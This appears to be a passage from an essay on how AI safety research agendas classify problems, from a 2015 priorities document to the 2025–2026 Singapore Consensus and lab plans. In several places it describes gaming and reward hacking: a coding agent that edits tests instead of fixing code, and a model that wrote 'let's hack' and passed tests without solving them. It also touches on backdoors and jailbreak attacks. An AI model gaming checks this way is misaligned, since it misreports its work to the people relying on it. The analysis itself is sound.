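Verification lost the most prominence in the later agendas. Amodei and colleagues praise the engineers who verified the US aircraft collision avoidance system, but they say that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning. In the 2018 and 2021 schemes, it is one of several ways to make a model robust.

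Later laboratory agendas divided the problems of validity, placing wrong goals under specification or alignment and false assumptions about the inputs mostly under robustness. They also divided security, because an attacker can alter a model's inputs, plant a hidden flaw called a *backdoor* during training, or attack ordinary software around the model. A face recognition system with a backdoor might work normally until someone wearing a particular piece of jewelry asks to enter the building.

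Dietterich and Horvitz still included socioeconomic effects as a class of risk, but the laboratories' technical agendas left economics and law out of their main research problems. Amodei's team strongly supported work on economics and policy but listed it as related research. Hendrycks's team called policy work integral to safe use but proposed only problems for machine-learning researchers. Leaving these subjects out made the papers shorter and their audience clearer, so it is weak evidence of what the researchers thought important. But someone who learned what "AI safety" meant from these agendas would picture a much smaller field than the one in the 2015 document, which begins with the labor market.

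### Two failures under each scheme

Suppose stickers on a stop sign make a car misread it. The car's camera receives the same image whether someone put the stickers there to cause a crash or a child liked the colors.

Under the 2015 scheme, a deliberate alteration is primarily a security problem, though it also raises questions in the other three categories. Dietterich and Horvitz's list would put such an attack under cybersecurity and the child's stickers under bugs, as a surprising input. *Concrete Problems* treats the child's stickers as distributional shift but leaves the attack outside its agenda, listing what a "malicious adversary" can do as a related problem. Separating the two cases would be inconvenient for a car designer, because the same repair might deal with both.

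DeepMind's 2018 scheme and *Unsolved Problems* avoid the difficulty by putting both cases under robustness. *Unsolved Problems* gives a longer list of awkward stop signs. Some are tilted, partly hidden or made of lights. A driver should ignore others, such as a sign printed on a shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. A car that stops for the shirt has read the sign correctly and still made a mistake, so accurate recognition isn't enough.

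A coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests instead. In 2015 terms, this is a validity problem, because "all tests pass" was the wrong requirement. It also fits the Sorcerer's Apprentice, reward hacking, DeepMind's specification category, and *proxy gaming*, which *Unsolved Problems* lists under alignment. The schemes agree much more closely on this failure than on the stop sign.

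But the agreement depends on how the agent was trained. Suppose it earned 1 point whenever all tests passed. Editing a test would earn the point, but the hidden score that Leike and colleagues use would be 0 because the program doesn't work. The reward and the hidden score differ, so the problem is specification. Now suppose the developers subtract 2 points for every edit, and the agent stops editing tests during training but starts again in an unfamiliar project. Editing would now earn −1, a bad result on both the reward and the hidden score, so by the same rule the problem is robustness. DeepMind's 2018 scheme would still place it under specification, because what the agent learned differs from the design. An outsider who sees only the edited tests can't tell which way the agent was trained.

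Fixing the coding agent in the first history can require robustness research, even if a scheme classifies the case under alignment. Hendrycks's team compares proxy gaming to an attack. A network whose work is scored by another network has an incentive to find inputs that the scorer rates wrongly, much as an attacker looks for adversarial examples. The team therefore recommends making the scoring network robust to attack and testing it regularly for loopholes.

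### Did the 2015 document anticipate these agendas?

The verification theorem in the 2015 document guarantees requirements ψ if assumptions φ hold. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) describes something very similar, called machine learning with contracts. A contract states what a component will do and under which conditions. According to the paper, most learned models have only an implicit and "extremely brittle" contract, that they will perform well if the data they meet in use have the same distribution as the training data. In 2015 terms, the matching distributions can be read as φ and the good performance as ψ. Distribution shift then makes φ false, and the 2016 proposal to look for weaker contracts is a search for assumptions that hold more often.

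One of the methods they review shows what a weaker φ looks like. Suppose a pedestrian detector makes 19 errors on 950 daytime test pictures and 15 errors on 50 night pictures. Its overall error rate is 34 in 1,000, or 3.4 percent. In a new city, half of the pictures are taken at night. The engineers can weight each test picture by how much more common its type is in the new city. A daytime picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and a night picture gets 0.5/0.05 = 10. The estimated error rate is then

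(19 × 0.53 + 15 × 10)/1,000 ≈ 16 percent.

The old φ required the new pictures to have the same distribution as the test pictures. The new φ allows the share of night pictures to change, provided that the new night pictures are like the old ones. This is still a strong assumption, and nobody can check it fully without labels from the new city. The estimate is also unsteady, since it counts every night picture ten times. If chance had produced 10 errors at night instead of 15, the estimate would have been 11 percent.

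Wrong requirements resemble reward hacking even more closely. The 2015 robot that dumps dirt and collects it again exploits its objective in the same way as the 2016 cleaning robot that covers a mess. Russell and colleagues also compared manipulating reward signals to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Unsolved Problems* cites the same law to explain proxy gaming.

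In the 2015 framework, engineers write the assumptions φ and requirements ψ, build the system and then try to prove the theorem. That order doesn't work for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can write a ψ that defines which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Developers instead collect labeled pictures, train a model and count its errors. They measure robustness on a new set of pictures, and often learn which assumptions the model depended on only when the error rate rises.

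When φ is false, the 2015 theorem guarantees nothing, and the remedy is to choose a better φ. Robustness in the 2016 sense largely concerns how the model behaves in this situation. It should detect that conditions have changed and slow the car down or request help, even though nobody listed the new conditions in advance.

Learned models also lack the parts that the 2015 approach relied on. Hendrycks and colleagues write that these models lack modularity and encapsulation (the separation of a component's inner workings from everything outside it), and that short patches can't make them error-free. They note that safety methods for electrical and mechanical equipment didn't carry over to the new problems of software, and they expect that software safety methods won't carry over to machine learning either.

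"False assumption" and "wrong requirement" are so general that one or the other describes even a bridge that collapses in a strong wind. A later list of AI failures was likely to fit them too, so the match is only weak evidence of foresight.

On balance, the 2015 document did better at anticipating the laboratories' later questions than their later research. It came closest to their agendas with its long-term question of how learned concepts carry over to new contexts. The laboratories made that question central and applied it to models already in use.

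### Citations and people

Later authors could have arrived at similar categories without reading the 2015 document, because they shared its sources. Machine-learning researchers had studied distribution shift for years, and the example of the dirt-dumping vacuum comes from a textbook most of them knew. Citations and careers are better evidence of influence, and they suggest that the document had some, but less than the similar categories would suggest on their own.

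*Concrete Problems* cites both the open letter and the priorities document in a short section on other calls for safety work. It describes the document as covering several other topics along with a briefer discussion of accidents. It credits its inspiration to informal writings by two of its authors, one of them Paul Christiano. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a DeepMind agenda on learning people's intentions from their feedback, lists the priorities document first among the earlier taxonomies and problem definitions it builds on. *Unsolved Problems* calls the priorities document "an early work" that helped identify safety problems, but says that its own themes, such as robustness, extend those of *Concrete Problems*. None of the three papers adopts the priorities document's four categories.

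The influence of the grants is easier to trace. *Concrete Problems* acknowledges Christiano's FLI grant by number. Jacob Steinhardt, another co-author, worked with the grantee Percy Liang on estimating a model's errors without labels. The robustness section of *Concrete Problems* discusses such estimates and cites the system by Khani, Rinard and Liang that answers only when every possible rule agrees. It credits the idea of estimating errors without labels to a 2010 paper, so the grants supported this work but did not start it. Steinhardt and John Schulman also co-wrote *Unsolved Problems*, and this overlap explains part of the similarity between the 2016 and 2021 agendas.

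Victoria Krakovna co-founded FLI, commented on a draft of *Concrete Problems*, joined DeepMind and co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, was on the scientific committee of the Puerto Rico conference and also co-wrote *Gridworlds*. These connections show that the people behind the later schemes knew the 2015 agenda well, but not which ideas came from it. Someone who knew the agenda's four categories and chose different ones may have found the original four unhelpful. The small, close community that FLI helped bring together probably mattered more than how the agenda divided the field.

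### The Singapore Consensus

The 2015 vocabulary reappeared in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries had met in Singapore that April to agree on priorities for technical safety research. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark were on the planning committee, and Tegmark also helped coordinate the writing. Steinhardt took part, as did Richard Mallah, who had given major input to the 2015 document.

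The Consensus has three areas: risk assessment, development and control. Development covers specification and validation, design, and verification, and its wording is evidence of the 2015 document's influence. The Consensus uses the questions "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" in Russell and colleagues' wording rather than Boehm's. It also opens its section on development with the 1994 quotation from Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that introduces robustness in the 2015 document. Some of the same people worked on both texts, so this is continuity more than independent adoption, although more than 100 participants had the chance to object.

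Several of the old terms have new meanings:

| Term | 2015 document | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Methods that give high confidence in formal properties | Any justification or guarantee that a system meets its specification, including simulated attacks and study of a model's inner workings |
| Validity | Whether a system that meets its requirements avoids unwanted behavior | How well a test measures what it is supposed to measure; "validation" covers most of the old meaning |
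| Control | Meaningful human control once a system is running | Monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed |
| Robustness | The whole field | Behaving as intended in many circumstances, including on unfamiliar and hostile inputs |

The term "robustness" narrowed in meaning as "verification" broadened. The broad meaning of robustness now seems to be called "alignment." The 2025 Consensus reports that much current research uses that word to mean "ensuring that AI behaves as intended," which is nearly what Russell and colleagues had meant by robustness.

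The 2025 text has no separate area for security and discusses robustness under both design and verification. Under design, robustness means training models to resist hostile inputs, harmful changes to their parameters, and *distillation*, in which someone trains a new model to imitate an existing one. Including distillation stretches the usual meaning of robustness, since it concerns copying rather than how well the model performs. Under verification, robustness means testing models with attacks and in settings with many other agents.

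*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed a second meeting in May 2026, again with Russell and Tegmark on the committee. It keeps specification, validation, verification and control, and adds a fourth main area, societal resilience, which means preparing institutions and infrastructure for failures and misuse. The report explains that a growing number of incidents had shown the limits of prevention. The new area brings back part of the social side of the 2015 document, although policy research remains outside the report's scope.

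Robustness has an even smaller place in the 2026 Consensus. The design section is now called "Adversarial Robustness" and deals with malicious attacks. Harmful changes to a model's parameters are now covered in a section on models that anyone can download, and the section on robustness testing is now called "Red-teaming," a term for simulated attacks. The general definition still includes unfamiliar inputs, but attackers get most of the attention, probably in part because their attacks keep working. The 2026 Consensus cites a competition that found more than 60,000 successful ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products. It also reports that such attacks now take much more effort because of developers' work.

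The report largely leaves out the misread stop sign example because it concentrates on general-purpose AI and excludes self-driving cars as narrow systems. Under specification, it describes a case much like the coding agent example, in which a model wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and then found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. The report returns to reward hacking under control, because models that exploit loopholes in safety tests make the results hard to trust. On proofs, the contributors say that quantitative guarantees are not yet common or practical for the most capable systems.

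### Robustness in current laboratory agendas

Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI took part in Singapore in 2025, but as individuals. The companies' own agendas divide the field differently, mostly by who or what causes the harm.

Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe four kinds of risk in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). In *misuse*, a person uses an AI to do harm. In *misalignment*, the AI knowingly does something its developer didn't want. A *mistake* is harm that the AI causes without realizing it. *Structural* risks arise from interactions among many people and systems, with no single one at fault. Their technical plan covers misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes.

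The 2025 plan nearly reverses the emphasis of *Concrete Problems*. It sets aside mistakes, such as a car misreading a weathered stop sign. The coding agent, however, counts as misaligned if it knew that its developer wouldn't want the tests edited. The plan still includes robustness as a means to other ends. To prevent misuse, developers need models that resist jailbreaks. They also need "robust training" so that a model that behaves well on its training data keeps doing so in unfamiliar situations.

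Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) has a section on adversarial robustness, mainly about jailbreaks, alongside sections on evaluating models, controlling models that might be untrustworthy, and supervising models on tasks that people find hard to check. OpenAI's *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025) treats resistance to hostile inputs as one of several layers of defense. Neither company uses "robustness" to mean safety in general.

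Specifications, one element of the 2015 approach, have come back in a different form. Developers now publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, which the 2026 Consensus calls an emerging best practice. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. These documents are in ordinary language, and developers train and test models against them but do not prove that the models comply.
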